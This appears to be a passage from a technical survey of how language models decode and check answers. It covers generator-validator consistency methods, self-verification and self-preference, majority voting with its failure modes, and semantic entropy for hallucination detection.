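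Grading matters even more when training appears to destroy knowledge. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. The model's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its multiple-choice scores on general subjects held steady. In a sample of 300 answers marked wrong only after fine-tuning, 77% had mismatched format or length, and putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300.

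### The sampler or the distribution

These results help locate the fault in a wrong answer. Either the right answer has the most probability, summed over all its wordings, and the sampler misses it, or the distribution favours a wrong answer. The first case is like a search error in beam search, and the second is like a model error.

Some errors do come from the sampler. On some of Yang and colleagues' questions, greedy decoding was wrong although at least 65 of 128 samples were right. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" all begin accepted names for it and together had about half the probability, but greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most likely single token at 0.31. This is the same problem as the two pen names in the worked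 example.

Errors like this seem to be uncommon. Yeom and colleagues found that in 16% to 47% of wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned models, the model had given the right answer's possible first tokens a probability of at least 0.2. This share rose with model size. But in about 80% of these cases, greedy decoding picked a right first token and made the mistake later, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Only 3% to 10% of all errors began with a wrong first token even though right ones had a probability of at least 0.2.

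Yeom and colleagues thus find far more errors after the first token than Sok and colleagues do. Strict grading may be part of the reason. Yeom and colleagues counted a reply as wrong unless it contained a listed answer, so some of the answers that "went astray" may have been right. Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.7% under their grading on a mix of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, while Sok and colleagues' judge gave it 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on Natural Questions.

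The evidence suggests that most of these errors come from the model's probability distribution rather than from the decoding method. In Sok and colleagues' data, the right first token ranked below 50th in 41% of errors, too low for greedy decoding or low-temperature sampling to normally select it. Voting and beam search each raised accuracy by 3 points or less. When Yang and colleagues kept greedy decoding and changed only the model, accuracy rose by much more.

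Fixing a fault in the next-token distribution does not always require retraining, because the distribution depends on the preceding text. Reasoning before the answer adds to that text and can make a previously unlikely answer likely. When Llama 3.1 70B made 16 attempts per question with reasoning, at least one was right on 47% of the questions it had answered wrongly without reasoning. A system without the answer key would still need a way to identify a correct attempt.

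## Answers that a model gives and then rejects

A system without an answer key can have the model write several answers and check each one, then return the answer that does best. The check is then part of the decoding policy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, uses the name P(True) for the probability that the model assigns to "True" when it checks an answer. The paper found these scores encouragingly accurate on a range of tasks, and they improved when the model first saw many of its own samples.

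A model can contradict its own answer when asked to check it. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. Here the answer was right and the check was wrong, but the reverse also happens. A contradiction therefore shows that either the answer or the check is wrong, but not which one.

### How often the two roles agree

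The ChatGPT example comes from Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They define generator-validator consistency as the share of cases in which a model's verdict matches what it was meant to produce. For some tasks, they asked the generator for a correct or an incorrect answer at random, and the validator had to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. For others, the validator had to pick the intended answer from two texts in random order. Guessing scores 50% in both designs, whereas a validator that always says yes would score 100% if they had only counted how often the model approved its own answers.

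Li and colleagues tested models on six tasks. On average, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time and GPT-4 75.8%, excluding the task on harmful questions. These models are long out of date, but the fine-tuning experiment that followed is still informative. Li and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter version of Alpaca answer many questions and check its answers. They discarded the cases where its check disagreed with its answer, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process twice with the improved model. This method needs no labelled answers. The table shows Alpaca before training and after three rounds, with answer quality on a scale of 0 to 100.

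| Task | GPT-4, consistent | Alpaca, consistent | Alpaca, quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6% | 62.9% → 96.5% | 66.8 → 72.7 |
| Changing one number in a sum to reach a target | 62.0% | 71.2% → 97.0% | 44.1 → 47.5 |
| Trivia questions | 95.3% | 79.9% → 96.4% | 66.3 → 67.5 |
| Rewriting a text in a given style | 94.3% | 75.9% → 93.9% | 89.2 → 88.4 |
| Keeping to a persona when the task conflicts with it | 52.0% | 49.0% → 98.0% | 41.8 → 83.7 |
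| Replying harmlessly to harmful questions | – | 51.6% → 82.8% | 75.4 → 83.7 |

Alpaca reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks, so its scores there are not comparable with GPT-4's. Training on all the cases left average consistency roughly unchanged, so the improvement came from filtering out the inconsistent ones.

Consistency rose on every task, but answers improved much less evenly. A model can become consistent by learning to accept its own wrong answers. On trivia, Alpaca became almost always consistent but got only about one more question in a hundred right. On the task of changing one number, answer quality reached 62.5 after the second round and fell back to 47.5 after the third, while consistency was 97% both times.

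Disagreement can also be useful. In one of the paper's sample prompts, the validator answers "False" when asked whether 4 × 7 + 3 × 11 = 52. The sum is 61, so a system that returned only approved answers would have correctly withheld 52.

### Asking for the same ranking of every candidate

Li and colleagues' measure covers only the answers that a model produces. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) requires the generator and the validator to rank all candidate answers alike, including those the model would rarely give. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, fails this test. Its most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", yet it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It also accepts that a poodle is a mammal, but gives "mammal" a low probability as the continuation of "A poodle is a kind of".

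Each candidate gets two scores, and the measure is the correlation between them across candidates. The generator's score is the log-odds of the answer's first token, and the validator's is the log of the ratio between its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". A correlation of 100 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

RankAlign is a training method that raises this correlation. It takes two question-and-answer pairs, w and l, where the generator gives w's answer a clearly higher probability than l's. It then penalises the validator for ranking them the other way round:

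loss = −log σ( β [log P(Yes | w) − log P(Yes | l)] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a difference. With β = 1, a validator that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 for w and 0.4 for l has a loss of 0.41. If it gives 0.4 for w and 0.8 for l, the loss is 1.10.

Training raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points across several models and tasks. For Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 76 to 94 on questions about categories, such as the one about poodles. On TriviaQA, where the researchers had only right answers to test, it rose from 19 to 57, but the generator and the validator both got worse at the task. The share of questions for which the generator ranked the first token of the right answer among its top 100 fell from 89% to 45%, and the share of right answers that the validator accepted fell from 64% to 40%. The generators of the two Llama models in the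 study lost little accuracy on the same questions.

RankAlign moves the validator towards the generator. If the validator always ranked answers as the generator does, it could never catch the generator's errors, and there would be no reason to have it. The researchers also tried moving the generator towards the validator, which closed less of the gap.

### Correct answers differ in how often people say them

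The main objection to RankAlign is that the generator's and validator's rankings should not match. Rodriguez and colleagues raise it themselves in their 2026 paper on validator-to-generator alignment, using noble gases as an example. Helium is a more likely answer than oganesson, but both are equally correct. Training the validator to copy the generator's ranking would therefore lower its score for oganesson, while training the generator to copy the validator's would make it name rare elements as often as common ones.

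Their solution is to work out how the two roles would be related in an ideal agent. Suppose the agent is unsure which answers are correct, and let p(S) be its probability that S is the full set of correct answers. Its validator's probability for an answer y adds up all the sets that contain y:

V(y) = Σ p(S), over sets S that contain y

When asked for a correct answer, the agent picks one from S and never goes outside it. It chooses y with probability π(y | S), which is higher for answers that people say often. Its overall probability of generating y is therefore

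G(y) = Σ p(S) π(y | S), over sets S that contain y
 = V(y) × a(y)

where a(y) is the average chance of choosing y when the agent takes y to be correct. When asked for an incorrect answer, the agent picks from outside S. By the same reasoning, it generates y with probability

G′(y) = (1 − V(y)) × b(y)

where b(y) is the average chance of choosing y when the agent takes y to be incorrect. Dividing G by G′ and rearranging gives

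V(y) / (1 − V(y)) = [G(y) / G′(y)] × r(y), with r(y) = b(y) / a(y)

The left side is the validator's odds that y is correct. The right side is how much more likely the agent is to say y when asked for a correct answer than when asked for an incorrect one, multiplied by a frequency term r. If a common word gets the same boost under both requests, r is 1 and frequency cancels out.

In an invented example with r = 1, the agent is 98% sure that helium and oganesson are noble gases and gives nitrogen a 2% chance of being one.

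| Answer | V | a and b | G | G′ | G / G′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.588 | 0.012 | 49 |
| Oganesson | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 0.00002 | 49 |
| Nitrogen | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.196 | 0.02 |

The generator assigns the wrong answer, nitrogen, four times the probability of the correct answer, oganesson. Under the corrected score, oganesson is level with helium, and nitrogen is far below both.

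Nobody can measure r, and Rodriguez and colleagues assume that it is close to 1. The weaker assumption that r is about the same for every candidate is enough to rank the answers to a single question. This assumption could still fail for an answer that people mostly mention as an example of a mistake.

Their training method, FLORA, uses log G(y) − log G′(y) as the generator's score. It estimates G′ either by prompting the model for an incorrect answer or, with less compute, by taking the probability of the answer's text without the question. It then trains the generator to rank answers to the same question in the same order as the validator does, and uses labelled examples where they exist.

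Much of the gap disappears without further training. On IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as including ten placeholders in an email, Gemma 2 9B's raw probabilities ranked a correct response above an incorrect one in 57.5% of pairs. Subtracting each response's log-probability without the prompt raised this to 81.0%. In one case, a short, generic email with too few placeholders had a high raw probability, much as short translations do in beam search.

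The next table shows the effect of training on instructions and on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs that the generator ranks correctly, then the generator's correlation with the validator. Every column, including the one without training, uses a corrected score.

| Test and model | Untrained | Labelled examples only | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
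| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 / 35.5 | 74.4 / 29.5 | 74.9 / 29.9 | 85.1 / 62.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen3.5 9B | 69.3 / 21.5 | 73.1 / 24.1 | 75.4 / 32.8 | 79.6 / 43.3 |
| Code, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 / 22.4 | 84.5 / 28.5 | 86.9 / 40.9 | 94.2 / 76.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 9B | 65.7 / 30.4 | 94.1 / 56.3 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 88.9 / 68.5 |

FLORA did best in three of the four rows, and the validator's own accuracy rose in all four, by about 3 to 17 points. But the instruction test had only 20 prompts, and the results depend heavily on which estimate of G′ is used. The table shows the text-alone version for instructions and the incorrect-answer version for code. With the incorrect-answer version, Gemma scored 60.8 on instructions, well below the untrained model. Rodriguez and colleagues scored fixed lists of responses and did not show that FLORA changes the answers a model gives under greedy decoding.

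### Settling the disagreement with a game

RankAlign and FLORA both change the model. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, leave it as it is and reconcile the two roles during decoding. Their method, equilibrium ranking, starts from a list of candidate answers, which can be multiple-choice options or samples from the model. The two roles then play a game with these rules:

1. A coin toss selects "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees the result.
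2. The generator picks a candidate to signal that result.
3. The validator sees the candidate and guesses the result of the toss.
4. Both score a point if the guess is right.

The players do best when they agree on which candidates count as correct, but they could agree on the wrong ones. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, they could use "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect" and win every round. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalize each player for moving away from its starting policy, which comes from the language model.

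The validator starts from the model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", adjusted to make the candidates comparable. The generator starts by comparing how likely the model is to give each candidate as a correct answer and as an incorrect one. This comparison ranks the candidates in the same order as G / G′ in FLORA, which came three years later.

In every round, each player adjusts its policy to the other's average play so far. After many rounds, the generator's policy comes close to

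π(y | correct) ∝ π₁(y | correct) × exp(Q(y) / λ)

where π₁ is its starting policy, Q(y) is half the average probability with which the validator has called y correct, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper uses λ = 0.1. A candidate that the validator always accepts can then gain a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over one that it always rejects. The validator's policy changes in the same way in response to the generator's. After 5,000 rounds, which take about a fifth of a second with four candidates, the system returns the candidate that one of the final policies rates highest.

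Suppose the generator initially gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, while the validator gives A 30% and B 70%. With the paper's settings, both players end up giving B more than 95%. B wins because the validator's initial preference was stronger, but the game doesn't test whether that preference was more likely to be right. The final probability is so high because the players reinforce each other, so reporting it to a user as the model's confidence would be misleading.

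Jacob and colleagues tested the method on two early LLaMA models. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. "Starting generator" is the generator's policy before any rounds of play.

| Test and model | Raw probability | Starting generator | Starting validator | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder science questions (ARC), 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
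| High-school reading (RACE), 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless replies, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The final ranking usually scores close to or above the better of the two roles, which is useful if one doesn't know in advance which role to trust. In the last row, however, it scored 8 points below the validator alone. On the science and reading tests, most of the gain over raw probability came from a step before the game, which compares each answer's probability as a correct answer with its probability as an incorrect one. The game itself added 2 to 3 points. On grade-school mathematics, the method scored 15.1% with the smaller model and 23.0% with the larger, compared with 14.7% and 22.5% for a majority vote over the same 20 samples.

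### When to believe the validator

None of these methods can show whether the generator or the validator is right when the two disagree. For facts, that depends partly on how well the model has learned them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them faded more slowly and only partly. A validator can therefore be more accurate than a generator on facts that a model has half learned or half forgotten.

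The same study suggests that when a fact has changed, the answers a model generates are more reliable than its judgments of answers. After the researchers replaced an answer throughout the training sentences, the models generated the new answer but, when judging answers, accepted both the old and the new. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 show a weaker form of this with pop charts. When asked whether a song held a certain position in a given week, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

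Davidson and colleagues illustrate the validator's advantage with an argument between Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is wrong, about the score of a 2013 basketball game. GPT-5.4 gives the right score for half of the games from that period when asked directly. When asked to check a proposed score, it accepts 80% of the right ones and rejects 88% of the wrong ones. If the two checks are independent, it accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4%, both 10% and neither 18%. Comparing these results with direct recall favours checking, because choosing between two scores is much easier than recalling one. But a coin toss would pick Bob's score half the time, so the checks clearly carry information.

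Checking helps a model much less when the wrong answers are its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. Their measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 87% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 27 points. If the verifier still accepts 90% of the right answers but also accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain drops to 6 points. If it accepts everything, the gain is zero.

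Models gained least from checking their own answers. The better a model was at solving problems, the more readily it accepted its own errors, and training in reasoning made this worse. Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest model families in their study had little left to gain because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for older families.

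Checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, where a proposed solution can be tested without solving the problem again, and least on questions of knowledge. This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' results, but they supplied the wrong answers from outside, whereas a model's own error is necessarily an answer that it rates as plausible. Several of Lu and colleagues' knowledge tests were also multiple-choice, so the right answer was already among the options given to the generator.

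Lu and colleagues recommend using a validator from a different model family, which gave larger gains. This can make a system more accurate but not necessarily more honest, because another model's judgment isn't evidence of what the first model holds to be true.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. The researchers also had every model check every other model's errors, without saying which model had made them. After adjusting for how lenient each checking model was and how convincing each answering model's errors were, they found that, for all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced it itself. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' errors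 would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

Without such controls, it is easy to mistake a validator's leniency for favouritism. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 was also worst at spotting Gemini's errors, so they may have been subtle. Models also differ in whether they favour their own work. *RefusalBench* (2025) had models write and then check test questions. Claude Sonnet 4 passed only 75.7% of its own, against a cross-model rate of 97.3%, while other models favoured their own by up to 25.8 points.

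In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own reasoning correctly 70% to 87% of the time over repeated rounds of correction, and larger models were not consistently better. The corrections still fixed more answers than they made wrong.

On the medical images, repeated checking mostly entrenched the errors. After five rounds in which the models used their own verdicts as feedback, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved by the validator. The models corrected at most 6%. Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem from scratch helped little, because the model made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

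Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and if the two answers differ, it works out what visible detail would tell them apart. It then looks for that detail in the image without seeing either answer, and keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it. This method accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best alternative that also hid the proposed answer.

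## Majority voting over many samples

Models are poor at catching their own errors, so another approach is to count answers instead of checking them. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model works through the same problem many times with some randomness, and the system returns the most common final answer, even if it received less than half of the votes. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for problems that a model reasons through before answering.

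### Adding up the reasoning paths

When a model reasons first, its output consists of a reasoning path r and a final answer a. The answer's total probability adds up all the paths that lead to it:

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r, a | q)

Greedy decoding follows one path and returns the answer it reaches. A correct answer may have many derivations, each with a small probability, just as author C in the worked example had two pen names. There are too many paths to list, but an answer's share of a large sample is close to its total probability at the temperature used. Majority voting therefore estimates which meaning is most probable after the model has reasoned. It is also a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which answers are compared by exact match.

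In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM subtracted only the 20 miles and put the stops 40 miles apart. In one sampled path, the model subtracted both distances and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA, the gain was only 1.7 points. These models are long obsolete, but two comparisons using a smaller model on algebra questions still help explain the method. Widening the beam from 1 to 10 lowered the model's accuracy from 23.6% to 16.1%, while going from one sample to a vote over ten raised it from 19.7% to 25.3%.

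The other comparison weighted each of PaLM's votes by the probability of its whole text, which cut accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 59.9%. More probable texts already appear more often in a random sample, so this weighting in effect counts their probability twice, as power sampling does at α = 2.

### When more votes help

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.40. The table shows how often a vote returns it when a single wrong answer has the other 0.60, and when six wrong answers have 0.10 each. Ties are broken at random.

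| Votes | One rival at 0.60 | Six rivals at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 47% |
| 5 | 32% | 60% |
| 15 | 21% | 86% |
| 41 | 10% | 99% |

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. With three votes, the right answer wins if it gets all three (0.4³ = 0.064) or exactly two (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288), a total probability of 0.352. As the number of votes grows, the vote settles on the most probable answer. A model that is right 40% of the time can therefore become nearly always right or nearly always wrong, depending on whether its errors are spread over many answers or concentrated on one.

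Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, showed that a test containing both kinds of question can produce a curve that rises and then falls. Suppose each question has two possible answers. A fraction α of the questions are easy, with the right answer at p₁ > ½, and the rest are hard, with it at p₂ < ½. When the curve has a peak, it lies at about

K* = 2 log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

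votes. With 60% easy questions at p₁ = 0.85 and 40% hard ones at p₂ = 0.40, K* is 5.2. Accuracy is 67% with one vote, 71% with five and 64% with 41, and it approaches 60% as the system gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Chen and colleagues found such curves in tests of GPT-3.5.

### Harm on individual questions

Majority voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Compared with taking one sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

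These results are compatible because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. Voting loses 20 points on a question where the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and loses the vote, but gains 50 where it has a probability of 0.5 and wins. The share of questions harmed also largely reflects the fact that these models favour a wrong answer on most of the test. Qwen's 64-sample vote was wrong about 63% of the time, and voting can do harm on any of those questions where a single sample would sometimes have been right. Llama's results are weaker evidence because its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

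Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared five-sample votes with greedy decoding on mathematics problems, using models of up to a billion parameters. Voting replaced a right greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems and did the reverse on 4% to 12.5%. It was more accurate in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and 3 points less accurate in the other. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples are the obvious solution, since the right answer was often among the five and still lost. But an answer that wins with two votes may be ahead by chance, and more votes would help if the right answer is the most probable one.

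### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Whether errors are scattered or concentrated depends partly on whether the model reasons at length. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate this effect, because the two usually differ in training too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the same two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The study also includes four other models, for a total of eight settings when each Qwen3 mode is counted separately. It uses five tests and eight samples per problem, or 74,944 samples in all.

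The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from the samples, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, this is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If four samples are wrong and three of them agree, C is 6/12, or one half. The table gives the average for each test, with reasoning off and then on.

| Test | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
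|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% → 51% | 30% → 49% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 14% → 26% | 10% → 19% |
| AMC, competition mathematics | 22% → 25% | 16% → 59% |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 65% → 77% | 61% → 74% |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 60% → 75% | 59% → 77% |

In all ten comparisons, a model's wrong answers matched each other more often when it reasoned. The problems a model gets wrong are also fewer and harder when it reasons, which could explain the difference. Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The increase appeared in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

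Voting should then work less well for reasoning models, but the overall results barely show it. Reasoning cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%, so concentrated errors could outvote the right answer on fewer problems. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. When fewer than half the samples were right, voting still gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models, a difference that could be due to chance.

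### Weighting and overriding the vote

Althoubi found that giving confident samples more weight, so that an outvoted answer could win, did not significantly improve on the plain vote. The study tried seven weighting methods on eight model settings and five tests, for 280 combinations. Some methods weighted votes by token probabilities or the length of the reasoning, and one used a learned mixture of six signals. Weighting left the result unchanged in 98.5% of cases, and when it changed the answer, the new one was right 56% of the time.

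Bahuguna's data suggest why confidence helps so little. When one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still favored its chosen option letter over the next best by odds of about 780 million to one. By the time it chose a letter, its reasoning had settled the answer. Right answers had somewhat larger margins than wrong ones across the whole test, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which is the comparison a weighted vote depends on.

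In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) had more success with a small ranking program trained on labelled examples. Its features include how common an answer is, how close it is in meaning to the other answers, and how similar the reasoning paths behind it are. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the ranker did better with 18 samples from Llama 3.1 8B than the plain vote did with 99. With 99 samples each, the ranker's relative gain in accuracy over the vote was 6.8% on PopQA and 3.6% on MATH-500. Factual answers can be worded in more ways than numbers can, so the ranker may partly be correcting for votes split between paraphrases. Voting alone had gained less than a point over greedy decoding on the obscure facts in *Inside-Out*.

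Another option is to collect new evidence and replace the majority answer only if that evidence is strong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 competition problems with three open reasoning models. A vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would not have corrected most of the errors.

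Ma and Zhang then generated eight more responses and overrode the vote if at least k of them agreed on a different answer. If R overrides correct an error and D introduce one, accuracy over N problems changes by (R − D)/N. When the extra responses were more reasoning from the same model, they rarely overrode the vote, and never at k = 7 or 8. Having the model write programs, then running them, worked better. At k = 5, the programs corrected 2.8 answers per 100 and made 0.7 correct answers wrong, while at k = 6 they corrected 2.6 and introduced no errors.

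Adding a more accurate model's responses to a weaker model's vote corrected up to 9 answers per 100. However, the combined vote had no clear advantage over the stronger model alone, even when the stronger model had only its eight responses. For the weakest of the three models, the combined vote always scored lower than a vote among the stronger model's eight responses.

### Agreement as a sign of confidence

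Wang and colleagues noticed that the voted answer was right more often when more of the samples agreed with it, and suggested using agreement to estimate uncertainty. Many systems now do so, for example to decide when to stop sampling or call a more expensive model.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each run had 50 samples per question. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond.

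| Model | Average agreement | Vote correct | Vote wrong despite at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but almost half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding later ran 48 of the questions under controlled conditions and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the mini model but no more accurate.

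Agreement predicts correctness much better in some other settings. When Althoubi paired problems that Qwen3 models got right on MATH-500 with problems they got wrong, the correctly answered problem had more agreement in over 90% of pairs. Agreement is a weaker signal on multiple-choice questions because lucky guesses are common and look the same as knowledge. Althoubi estimates that more than half of Gemma 3 12B's right answers on GPQA Diamond were lucky guesses. Frontier models can also be consistently wrong, even if they make fewer errors. Bahuguna cites a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions in which 60% of errors came with at least 80% agreement across rewordings of the question.

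Samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer without influencing one another. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some runs to estimate a model's preferences among the wrong answers to each question, then simulated independent draws with those preferences. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in other runs where the vote was wrong. Because all the samples come from one distribution, drawing more of them measures the model's preference more precisely but doesn't test whether that preference is correct.

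Repeated readings of a model's provisional answer along a single reasoning path are even weaker evidence. Some systems stop the reasoning early once this answer stops changing. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that these readings depend on mostly the same earlier reasoning, so they can all contain the same mistake.

### Semantic entropy and its blind spot

For free text, one can measure disagreement with the semantic entropy of *Semantic Uncertainty*. If P(c | q) is the total probability of the answers with meaning c, then

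H = −Σ_c P(c | q) log P(c | q)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.33, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one in 79% of pairs, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings and 70% for the model's own judgement of whether the answer was true. The method suits questions such as which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, where a model sometimes gave the right variant of the protein and sometimes a wrong one. It can also raise false alarms, as when the grouping program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

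Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy is meant for arbitrary errors and does not help when a model is consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) isolated consistent errors by selecting wrong answers where the greedy output and 15 samples all had the same meaning. On science questions, semantic entropy was higher for Llama 3.1 8B's varying errors than for its right answers in 88% of pairs, but higher for its unanimous errors in only 46%. The definition almost guarantees this drop, because a unanimous answer has an entropy of zero whether it is right or wrong. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many unanimous ones, so the errors that voting cannot catch became a larger share of the total.

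How often a model's samples all agree on a wrong answer depends heavily on the task. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, all the samples had the same meaning for 39% of hallucinated answers to ambiguous questions and 99% of those about financial summaries. Token probabilities still showed more uncertainty for these hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets, though with much overlap. Tan and colleagues also tried a probe on Llama's own internal states, which ranked unanimous errors correctly in 79% of pairs. Adding a probe on a second model that had read the same answer raised this to 87%.

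### Votes across different models

Letting several models vote might help if they make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's unanimous errors were also unanimous errors of the same kind for Llama 3.1 70B. But this figure may understate how much the models' errors overlap, because two models can share a tendency without both being unanimous.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the 15 included weaker models and identifying the best one requires an answer key. Still, using only strong models would not guarantee more varied errors. *Correlated Errors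 in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong.

### What the vote hides

Voting affects honesty differently from accuracy. In the earlier example with one rival, a single sample gives the right answer 40% of the time and a 41-vote system only 10%. But the vote reports the model's favoured answer, which is wrong here, 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample. If a model's favoured answer is the one it reaches most often after reasoning, voting is more faithful here than sampling once, though less accurate.

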